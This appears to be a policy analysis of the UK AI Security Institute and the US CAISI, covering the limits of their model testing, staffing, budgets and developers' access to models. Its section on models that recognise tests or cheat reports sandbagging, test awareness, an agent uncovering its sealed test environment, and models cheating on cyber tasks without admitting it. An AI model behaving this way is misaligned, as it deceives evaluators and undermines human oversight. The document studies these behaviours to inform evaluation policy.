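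UK AISI tests safeguards to inform governments about risks and to help developers fix weaknesses, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Developers benefit from these reports because they learn about flaws in their own models.

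The public learns less from government testing than governments and AI companies do. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that until December 2025 the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The institute still withholds the details of its high-risk tasks so that nobody can use them as instructions. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy means that most outsiders have to trust the institute's judgement instead of checking it.

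The Frontier AI Trends Report was UK AISI's first public overview of its results. It covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems and gives overall trends, mostly without naming the models or companies involved.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to someone early in a security career | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
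| Simplified tasks needed for a model to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below the experts, 2022 | 60% above, 2025 |

UK AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It estimated from other organisations' data that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

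No company had published a comparable series on its competitors' models, and a minister who wanted to know how fast the whole field was moving could now ask UK AISI. UK AISI planned to publish regular editions, but by late October 2026 it had not announced a second one on its blog. It had instead published separate findings that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling faster than before, and that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

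### What a failed test leaves open

The government's factsheet on the Trends Report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), promised an authoritative picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do". Testing is much better at establishing what a model can do than what it cannot. A model that completes a task fairly can do it, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools, more computing power or more attempts.

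The Mythos evaluation included a failure of this kind when the model could not complete UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that Mythos was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. About a month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

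A run of failed tests can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at an attack on each attempt, there is about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) that ten test runs will all fail, and testers could easily conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack. An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

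UK AISI accepts that it may underestimate what models can do. It often cannot train a model further on a dangerous task because developers do not give it the tools. It does not always build a special scaffold, and it does not run models for as long as it could. Its scores are therefore closer to minimum estimates than to upper limits. Developers face fewer of these restrictions and have usually worked with the model for months. UK AISI spent two weeks on a single cyber scaffold, which is about half of the 30 days with a model that the US government can ask for.

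Developers are therefore in a stronger position on some claims than on others. With one good demonstration, a government institute can confirm a company's claim that its model is dangerous. But if the company says the model is too weak to be dangerous and the institute finds nothing to the contrary, officials still have to rely on the testers' effort and the company's knowledge of elicitation.

### Models that recognise tests or cheat

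A model might also hide an ability deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that models can do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models had done so unprompted. It found no model that had reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. UK AISI cautions that its search tool may have missed subtler cases.

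It is hard to keep a test secret from the model being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and its own operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some tests more than others. A model that knows it is in a cyber range may still try its best to take over the network, in which case its score is still a fair measure of its ability. But if testers want to know whether a model would sabotage a user's work, its good behaviour in a test it recognises is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Governments can therefore be more confident in tests of what models can do than in tests of what they are inclined to do.

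Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if the model cheats. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or the test environment. The study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Mythos Preview, and all of them attempted to cheat in cyber challenges, according to CyberScoop. They did not reliably admit it when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A success is therefore solid evidence of an ability only after someone has checked how the model achieved it.

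It may be getting harder to catch a model doing something wrong. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people and monitoring systems do this. Many of these properties were weakening in UK AISI's pre-release tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Old results and unseen training

The Trends Report, published on December 18, 2025, described frontier models as still struggling with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks. Less than four months later, Mythos completed a 32-step attack. A newer version tested the following month completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could be luck, since two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The newer version's success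 in Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

Tests also go out of date. UK AISI said after the first Mythos evaluation that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that the institute was already building harder ranges with active defences. The forecast that developers' advantage will shrink depends on the cost of testing rising slowly. A range that takes months to build but becomes too easy within a few months of use makes testing more expensive, even if running each model gets cheaper.

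Testing a finished model also reveals little about how the developer made it. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. They can measure how good a model is at hacking without knowing which data or training method produced that skill, or whether the developer's next model is likely to be much better. Testing therefore barely reduces the developer's knowledge advantage on those questions.

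*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which UK AISI published in October 2026, says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially because risks now arise while companies are still developing a model. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that the company has already been using for months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies a similar gap. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. UK AISI wants to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards. Its guidance does not try to impose requirements, so it still needs developers' cooperation to close the gap.

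### What kind of expertise the testers have

Collins and Evans distinguish interactional expertise, which is enough to converse with specialists, from contributory expertise, which is enough to do their work. A science journalist who has covered particle physics for years may be able to follow an argument between physicists and notice its weak point, but could not run their experiment. This distinction helps explain where government testers are strong.

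UK AISI's staff have contributory expertise in evaluation. They build ranges, design scaffolds, break safeguards and develop methods that other testers adopt. They also help decide what counts as a sound test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, while its members were still discussing basic questions about how to test AI agents. Because the field is so young, the people who write its methods can plausibly claim to know them as well as anyone at a company does.

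Government testers know less about training frontier models than about testing them. UK AISI has trained small models for its research on persuasion, and some of its staff used to work for frontier developers. But nobody at the institute trains a frontier model, and a former employee's knowledge of a company's methods becomes less useful with every generation of models. Most testers probably have only interactional expertise in training, which is enough to ask good questions and recognise an evasive answer, but not to answer the questions themselves. Rost's view that AI regulators mostly have interactional expertise therefore seems roughly right about training but too pessimistic about testing.

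Ministers and legislators also need some interactional expertise. When they hear that Mythos solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, they need to know to ask whether the network had defenders. Officials who can't ask that will end up deferring to someone, and the institute only gives them a choice of whom to defer to.

### AI help for small teams

AI can already take over part of the testers' work. UK AISI uses language models to grade, from 1 to 10, the laboratory instructions that other models write. It also used an automated monitor to look for sandbagging in the 2,700 test records. One person spending an hour on each record would need about a year and a half to read them all. CAISI built a similar AI tool to search its own past tests for cheating. UK AISI has also released software that helps people follow an agent's work, and a program that stops repeating a test once the result is precise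 enough.

A small institute can therefore test more models than its staff could alone. The gain is largest in running tests and searching records. It is probably smaller in deciding which threats matter, persuading a developer to switch off a filter or judging whether an unfamiliar weapon design would work. Developers have these tools too, so their lead may not narrow.

Automated grading could make governments dependent on developers in a new way. If an institute uses a company's model to grade answers, the company could change or withdraw it, and might be able to see the confidential questions that pass through its servers. The grader might also have the same blind spots as the model under test, especially if both came from the same developer. A government that relied on such a grader would indirectly be accepting the company's judgement, even if its own staff had designed the test.

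Institutes can limit this dependence in several ways. In a cyber range, they can usually confirm a success from the state of the network, so they don't need an AI to grade it. Grading biology tests takes more judgement, but UK AISI checked some of its automated grades against laboratory experiments and treats the quality of its AI graders as an open research problem. An institute could also run an open-weight model as the grader on its own machines, where nobody outside could alter it or see the questions. The model would be some months behind the best ones, which may be good enough for marking a written protocol but not for spotting a frontier model that is trying to conceal what it did.

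## Staff, pay and budgets at the UK and US institutes

Even with AI tools, an institute needs expert staff, and it has to compete for them with the companies whose models they will test. The British government has hired far more of these experts than the American government has, even though the two offer similar salaries.

### Staff and budgets since 2023

The British effort started in 2023 as a £100 million taskforce under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In an answer to Parliament, DSIT said the taskforce had 14 researchers and that the department intended to hire more (*Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). UK AISI had about 30 researchers in 2024. By the end of March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

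UK AISI also employs policy, operations and national security staff. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, lists a total of about 200 staff. The New York Times figure of roughly 100 employees therefore seems to cover only the technical staff.

In the table, a dash means there is no reliable figure. CAISI's staff number for 2026 is an estimate. US budgets are for fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

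| Year | Institute | Technical staff | All staff | Budget | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK AISI | 14 | – | £100 million for the taskforce | Ian Hogarth, chair |
| 2023 | CAISI | – | – | – | Announced late in the year |
| 2024 | UK AISI | About 30 | – | – | Hogarth, chair; Ollie Ilott, director |
| 2024 | CAISI | – | – | $10 million | Elizabeth Kelly, director |
| 2025 | UK AISI | Over 100 by March 2026 | – | – | Adam Beaumont, interim director from September |
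| 2025 | CAISI | – | – | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Kelly until February |
| 2026 | UK AISI | Over 100 | About 200 | £66 million a year | Beaumont; by November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| 2026 | CAISI | – | Perhaps 30 to 65 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Collin Burns for four days, Chris Fall for three months, then an acting director |

UK AISI grew from 14 researchers to more than 100 technical staff in under three years, which is good evidence that a government can hire testers. Whether it has hired enough depends on how much they have to cover. The institute works on at least eight subjects, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards and AI's influence on people's opinions. That leaves about a dozen people for each subject, and they have to keep up with several companies' models. If two or three specialists left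 a team of that size, the institute might have to drop a line of tests.

UK AISI's budget is unlikely to grow much. The institute gives its funding as £66 million a financial year, and DSIT has allocated it £240 million for the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. If the two figures cover the same kinds of spending, its budget will be flat or slightly smaller until 2030. It could then run the same tests every year only if their cost stops rising, or if AI tools save enough money to make up the difference. The New York Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million but does not give the years.

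### How far apart the two budgets are

Press reports seem to differ on the size of the funding gap between the two institutes. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. ABC News reported that CAISI's allocation was about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

Most of the difference comes from a $10 million loan to CAISI from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million, which is 5.9 times that total and 8.8 times the appropriation alone. The £60 million average is worth about $80 million, or eight times the appropriation.

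Six is the fairer ratio for fiscal 2026, because CAISI could spend the loan that year. The fiscal year and the loan both ended on September 30, 2026, so eight is now more accurate unless CAISI gets new money.

IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match what Britain spends on its institute as a share of its total government budget, which makes the gap look much bigger. This comparison partly reflects the two governments' priorities, but it is little help in judging what CAISI needs. A test of a model's hacking skills costs about the same in Washington as in London, and a country does not need more testers just because its government is larger.

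None of these accounts gives a headcount for CAISI, but they contain enough to estimate one. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI therefore had fewer than 67 people if Transformer was counting all 200 people at UK AISI, or about 30 if it was counting only the technical staff. The lower end of that range fits CAISI's budget better, since $15 million would pay for about 33 people at the rates IFP uses.

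### What CAISI would need

IFP began its costing with CAISI's duties. It took the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 announcement and sorted them into four kinds of work. It then estimated the staff needed for each, after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing levels at bodies such as UK AISI. For an "equipped" CAISI, able to do everything on the list, the costs came out as follows:

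- Bringing frontier AI expertise into government would cost $3.5 million a year.
- Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million.
- Monitoring the field and running evaluations would cost $13.7 million.
- Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry would cost $10.2 million.

These add up to $52 million. Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would have to skip many secondary tasks and do little with industry or other governments.

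IFP assumed every employee would cost about $350,000 a year. That figure is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. IFP then added 10 per cent for further overheads, and increased the resulting total by 10 per cent for contracts and 8 per cent for computing, which brought the cost to about $454,000 per employee. Dividing each budget or proposal by that figure gives a rough estimate of how many people it would support.

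| Budget or proposal | Amount a year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| Appropriation and loan for fiscal 2026 | $15 million | 33 |
| House bill | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's limited CAISI | $26 million | 57 |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's equipped CAISI | $84 million | 185 |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte's estimate of the need | $100 million | 220 |

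At the same rate, UK AISI's $88 million would support about 194 people, close to the 200 it has. The match is partly luck, because UK AISI also gives out research grants. Nor is it an independent check, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as a guide. Still, it is some evidence that IFP's numbers are realistic for an institute of this kind.

The estimate may be too low for both engineers and computing. IFP expects CAISI to need most of its engineers early on, to build tests, after which they could move to other work. This looks optimistic, since Mythos nearly outgrew UK AISI's cyber ranges within months. If CAISI had to keep rebuilding its tests, it would need those engineers permanently. The computing allowance of only about $6 million a year could also be too low if models keep doing better the longer testers run them. IFP says that its flat salary is too low for senior technical staff and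 too high for administrators.

### Proposals for more money

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, including $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The request would pay for roughly the limited version of CAISI. The administration wrote it before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities led officials to hurriedly form a task force and call bank executives to an emergency meeting.

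In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, that would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte told a hearing the following month that CAISI needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft bill he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise that amount.

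FedScoop reported that Obernolte had already offered an amendment to put the larger sum, $100 million, in the committee's bill, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer gave a different reason, a House rule that held the bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Even with the amendment, the bill would only have authorised the spending, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

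The Commerce Department could increase CAISI's budget without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP says that around 70 per cent of it is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 per cent of the flexible part. Other NIST laboratories would lose that money, so their leaders would have good reason to object. But the US can afford to give CAISI more, and its small budget reflects a choice about priorities.

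IFP also suggests a nonprofit NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropies could pay for partnerships and fellowships. CAISI already depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. Donations from the same companies would give it another reason to avoid offending them and make its findings harder to trust.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) more money and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI may sincerely want better tests, but it would also help the company win officials' trust if a well-funded institute tested its models and found no serious problems.

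### Hiring for less than the companies pay

UK AISI pays staff other than its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). It also contributes 28.97 per cent of salary to their pensions, which adds another £42,000 at the top salary. The New York Times reported that many staff had turned down pay packages from companies worth several million dollars.

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. That is equally true in Britain, where UK AISI's top salary is almost the same as the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing leading technical talent into government despite its lower pay. Pay alone therefore cannot explain why CAISI is so much smaller, and the more obvious explanation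 is that it has never had the money for more posts.

There may still be a limit to how many experts will give up most of their income to work for a government. UK AISI advertised only eight openings in autumn 2026, and at least four of them were general invitations to express interest. This suggests that the institute is near its planned size, which would fit its flat budget. The small number of openings does not show whether the institute could double its technical staff if ministers wanted it to.

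Comparing the institutes with developers' own safety teams is harder, because each company decides whom to count as safety staff. The companies' teams also work mostly on their own models, while UK AISI has to understand every developer's. Wallich, who developed a training course with a colleague at UK AISI, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that safety staff and investment at public institutions are not growing as fast as private AI research. He is probably right, though checking the most important claims may not require a workforce that grows that fast.

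UK AISI also had to get around the civil service's hiring rules, which normally require fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the experts the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 UK AISI took this problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment and can allow exceptions when the civil service needs them.

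The institute and the Commission developed a system of "class approvals", which let the institute make a limited number of exceptional appointments without seeking approval for each candidate. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments regularly. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions it allowed and extended the system to other organisations.

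The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom UK AISI hired this way and reported between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is the civil service's director level, and directors normally run large teams. UK AISI's list includes its heads of testing and alignment, but also research engineers and software engineers. An engineer at the institute can therefore earn more than £100,000, the lowest salary it advertised for its Director. The system seems to have solved much of the problem of slow hiring and some of the problem of low pay, but all 15 appointments were temporary and approved for only 24 months.

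### Leaders who did not stay

CAISI has struggled to keep a director, although UK AISI was able to find 100 technical staff. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has served as CAISI's acting director as well. ABC News also reported other departures in November and an informal arrangement for CAISI officials to report to a White House office.

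Burns's removal points to a weakness in the argument that states can simply hire the experts they need. Most people who have worked on frontier models did so at a handful of companies. If a government is in dispute with one of those companies, it may distrust the company's former employees, however well qualified. This distrust does more harm when there are few other experts to hire.

According to Transformer, two people familiar with CAISI said in mid-2026 that the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research as before, even though its directors had left. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment at OpenAI. But a centre without a permanent director is in a weak position to ask for money or promise recruits a career. Obernolte's bill might help by giving CAISI a basis in law, which would make it harder for a future administration to close and could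 make recruits more confident that their jobs would last.

UK AISI replaced most of its leadership in the same year, with less disruption. Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been interim director since September 2025. In June 2026 the institute advertised for two equal co-leaders. The Director would handle policy, national security and operations, and the other would be responsible for science (UK AISI, *Chief Research Officer*). By the end of November the institute had two Directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who identify themselves as such in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

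Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and adviser to the prime minister at the end of September, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay at the institute as vice-chair and serve as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

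Ollie Ilott, UK AISI's former director, leads that taskforce, having since run AI policy at DSIT. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his appointment in August. The role is in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. When two of the institute's most experienced leaders left their posts, the British government kept at least part of their time. UK AISI lost some of their attention, but people who understand its work now work closer to the prime minister.

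### Tours of duty or a revolving door

Kratsios said he wanted CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and some of UK AISI's staff describe their own jobs in the same way. An expert on such a tour spends a couple of years in government and then moves on. In Britain this is partly because the exceptions that let UK AISI hire quickly are meant for fixed periods. Even the Director was expected to stay for a minimum of only three years, and the contract does not enforce this.

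Short stays have an advantage in this field because former employees' knowledge of a company's methods soon becomes outdated. An institute that regularly brings in people from the companies can keep that knowledge up to date, which a permanent staff could not. A two-year post may also appeal to researchers who would not consider a civil service career.

Some of what staff build remains after they leave. UK AISI still has its testing software and cyber ranges, which later recruits can improve. More than 400 civil servants have taken the course that Wallich, who now works at the Constellation Institute, helped to develop. UK AISI's technical staff also grew through these years, so it must have hired people faster than it lost them.

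But two years is a short time for new staff to learn what is dangerous in a field like nuclear weapons, which few of them will have studied at an AI company. Tours of duty are therefore better for bringing in knowledge of frontier models than for building the hazard expertise that gives the state its main advantage over developers.

The prospect of a job at an AI developer also creates a conflict of interest, because testers who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to embarrass it. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, at a personal cost he called "expensive". Selling shares removes an existing financial interest, but it does not remove the conflict created by a possible job offer. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025.

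A tester who moves to a developer also takes knowledge of how the government tests models. A former UK AISI employee could keep the institute's secret tasks confidential and still have a good idea of which abilities it looks for and where its methods are weak. The developer would then know more about the government's tests, possibly without the government learning anything more about the developer.

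Little evidence so far suggests that staff's hopes of working for AI companies have made the institutes lenient. UK AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, including models from companies where its staff used to work. However, lenience would be easiest to hide in what testers decide not to pursue, and outsiders can see little of that.

The careers of a few well-known people are also a poor guide to what most staff do. Kelly went to a developer, Ilott stayed in government, Wallich went to an organisation that supports safety research, and Leung now divides her time between government and a university. The 15 senior appointments from 2025 will be a better guide, because their approvals start to run out in April 2027. If most of the 15 stay or take other public jobs, UK AISI will have turned temporary posts into lasting capacity. If most join the companies whose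 models they tested, UK AISI will have to replace much of its senior technical staff within about six months, and developers will gain people who know its methods well.

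## What developers have let the two institutes see

UK AISI has hired enough skilled people to test a frontier model well, but it can test only what a developer lets it access. The forecast that developers' advantage will shrink assumes that companies will grant access or that governments will require it. So far both institutes have depended on developers' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI would need legislation to gain the power to demand a model. The leading American developers have still given it a great deal of access since 2023, including to dangerous models with their safeguards off. In September 2026 it lost part of this access, apparently mainly because of a request from the White House.

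### How deep access can go

Access can mean anything from typing questions into a public chatbot to watching a company's engineers use a model the company has not announced. The table lists the kinds of access roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Kind of access | What a tester can check | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Whether a released model's safeguards hold | Anyone |
| Early queries | The same, before the public can use the model | UK AISI and CAISI, by agreement |
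| Safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its filters | UK AISI, for some models |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model cheated or noticed the test | UK AISI, for at least some models |
| Weights | What the model can do after further training | Anyone, for open-weight models |
| Training information | Where an ability came from and what the next model may do | Not UK AISI, reportedly |
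| Observation of internal use | What the company does with a model before release | No public sign that either institute has it |

UK AISI's first published results came from querying models that were already public. Its *Fourth progress report* describes the April 2024 tests, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. A university with enough expertise and money could have run similar tests. If an institute can query a model before release, it can run the same tests and tell the company about flaws in time to fix them before attackers have the model.

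UK AISI has also tested models with their filters switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), for example, the institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on general-release models such as Fable 5.

Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while it works through a problem. UK AISI has used them to look for cheating and sandbagging. The traces help only if they are fairly complete, and a developer could give testers a summary instead.

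If an institute holds a model's weights, nobody can withdraw its access. It can also train the model further on a dangerous task, which UK AISI often cannot do with closed models. Neither institute is publicly known to hold the weights of a closed frontier model, but both can download open-weight models. According to UK AISI, recent open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed frontier models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap keeps narrowing, a government will be able to learn more about the frontier without a company's permission.

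None of this shows testers how a developer trained its model, and The New York Times reported that companies do not give UK AISI's researchers that information. Even published weights reveal little about training.

The ordering is only approximate, since a company could let an auditor see its training records but not query the model. The length of access matters as well as its depth. UK AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks, so it may learn less from a few days with an unfiltered model than from a month with a filtered one. Testers also need to know who can end the arrangement and who decides what they may publish.

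### Promises and agreements from 2023 to mid-2026

The British government persuaded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to open their models for research into the risks, according to Newsio's *Britain expands AI safety institute to San Francisco* (2024). The companies promised this in 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted. Press reports the following spring suggested that some of the companies were slow to hand over unreleased models. UK AISI's first published tests used public models, which fits those reports. But this is weak evidence, because the institute shared most of its results only with governments and companies at the time, and could have tested unreleased models without telling the public.

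The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Transformer reported that the institutes also have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing.

In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering advance clearance of new models. Companies that expected compulsory clearance had good reason to sign up for voluntary testing, so the agreements may reflect fear of regulation more than enthusiasm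 for CAISI.

Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer's sources said testing continued, and neither step shows that companies withdrew access. But the public could no longer find out from CAISI which models it was testing or what it had found.

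Developers' documents suggest that UK AISI was contributing more than CAISI. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, which describe the models' testing, both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but, according to Transformer, none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the administration may have preferred to keep CAISI's findings private. The cards are the companies' own publications, so they are better evidence that UK AISI had useful access than that CAISI did not.

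In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told Reuters that UK AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model (Sandle, 2026). Another minister had told the House of Lords in June that very few other organisations could examine Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The record of access

The table lists the main known agreements, tests and refusals. A dash means that there are no known public results.

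| Date | Developer and model | Institute | Access | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | UK AISI | Promise to open models | – |
| April 2024 | Publicly available models | UK AISI | Public queries | Headline results in May |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | CAISI | Testing agreements | Announcement |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), o1 | Both | Early queries | Joint reports |
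| April 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Access before general release | Cyber results six days after the announcement |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft, xAI | CAISI | Testing agreements | Web section, removed the same month |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos and Fable | Both | UK AISI before release; CAISI apparently days before Anthropic withdrew them | UK AISI's findings in the system card |
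| By mid-2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Testing; depth not public | UK AISI's findings in the model card |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards off; 43 runs | Incident report in August, further analyses in October |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra | UK AISI | Tested in the week of release | – |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None before release | – |
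| September 22, 2026 | Anthropic: Opus 5.5; OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | UK AISI | Reportedly none before US testing | – |
| November 2026 | New Anthropic and OpenAI models | UK AISI | Unclear | – |

The amount of time testers had is not public for any of these models, so a reader who learns that UK AISI "tested" a model cannot tell whether it spent two days or two months on the work. For example, if UK AISI started testing Astra in the week OpenAI released it, it had no time before the release for tests that take several weeks.

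On April 15, 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, British ministers cited UK AISI's testing of the model when they warned companies about cyberattacks (Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*).

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The American government created a second route to early access in the summer of 2026, and gave the main role in it to the NSA. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The Federation of American Scientists describes a process that works roughly as follows:

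1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models meet the classified threshold. These become "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to each covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

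The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model, and the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice has commercial and security consequences, since a power company with early access can look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get the model. A company that the government leaves out has no published criteria to cite in an objection. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

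The order also states that the government will not turn the voluntary process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. But within weeks the administration was restricting releases by other means. It first placed an export control order on Anthropic, which led the company to pull Mythos and Fable, Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The Commerce Department had been concerned that users could get past the models' safeguards. The government later let Anthropic restore access.

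About two weeks after the export control order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. Its executives said at a briefing that the voluntary testing framework promised in the order did not exist yet.

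Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August. The framework covers only hacking abilities, so an American developer could take part fully without showing the government anything about biological weapons. CAISI's separate agreements may fill that gap, but it is hard to tell how well while the centre cannot publish its assessments.

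The review also applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Exempting open-weight models is strange on security grounds, because early testing matters more for them. A developer can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a serious flaw, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall published weights. The exemption makes more sense if the administration wanted to avoid slowing American open-weight developers, who compete with Chinese ones.

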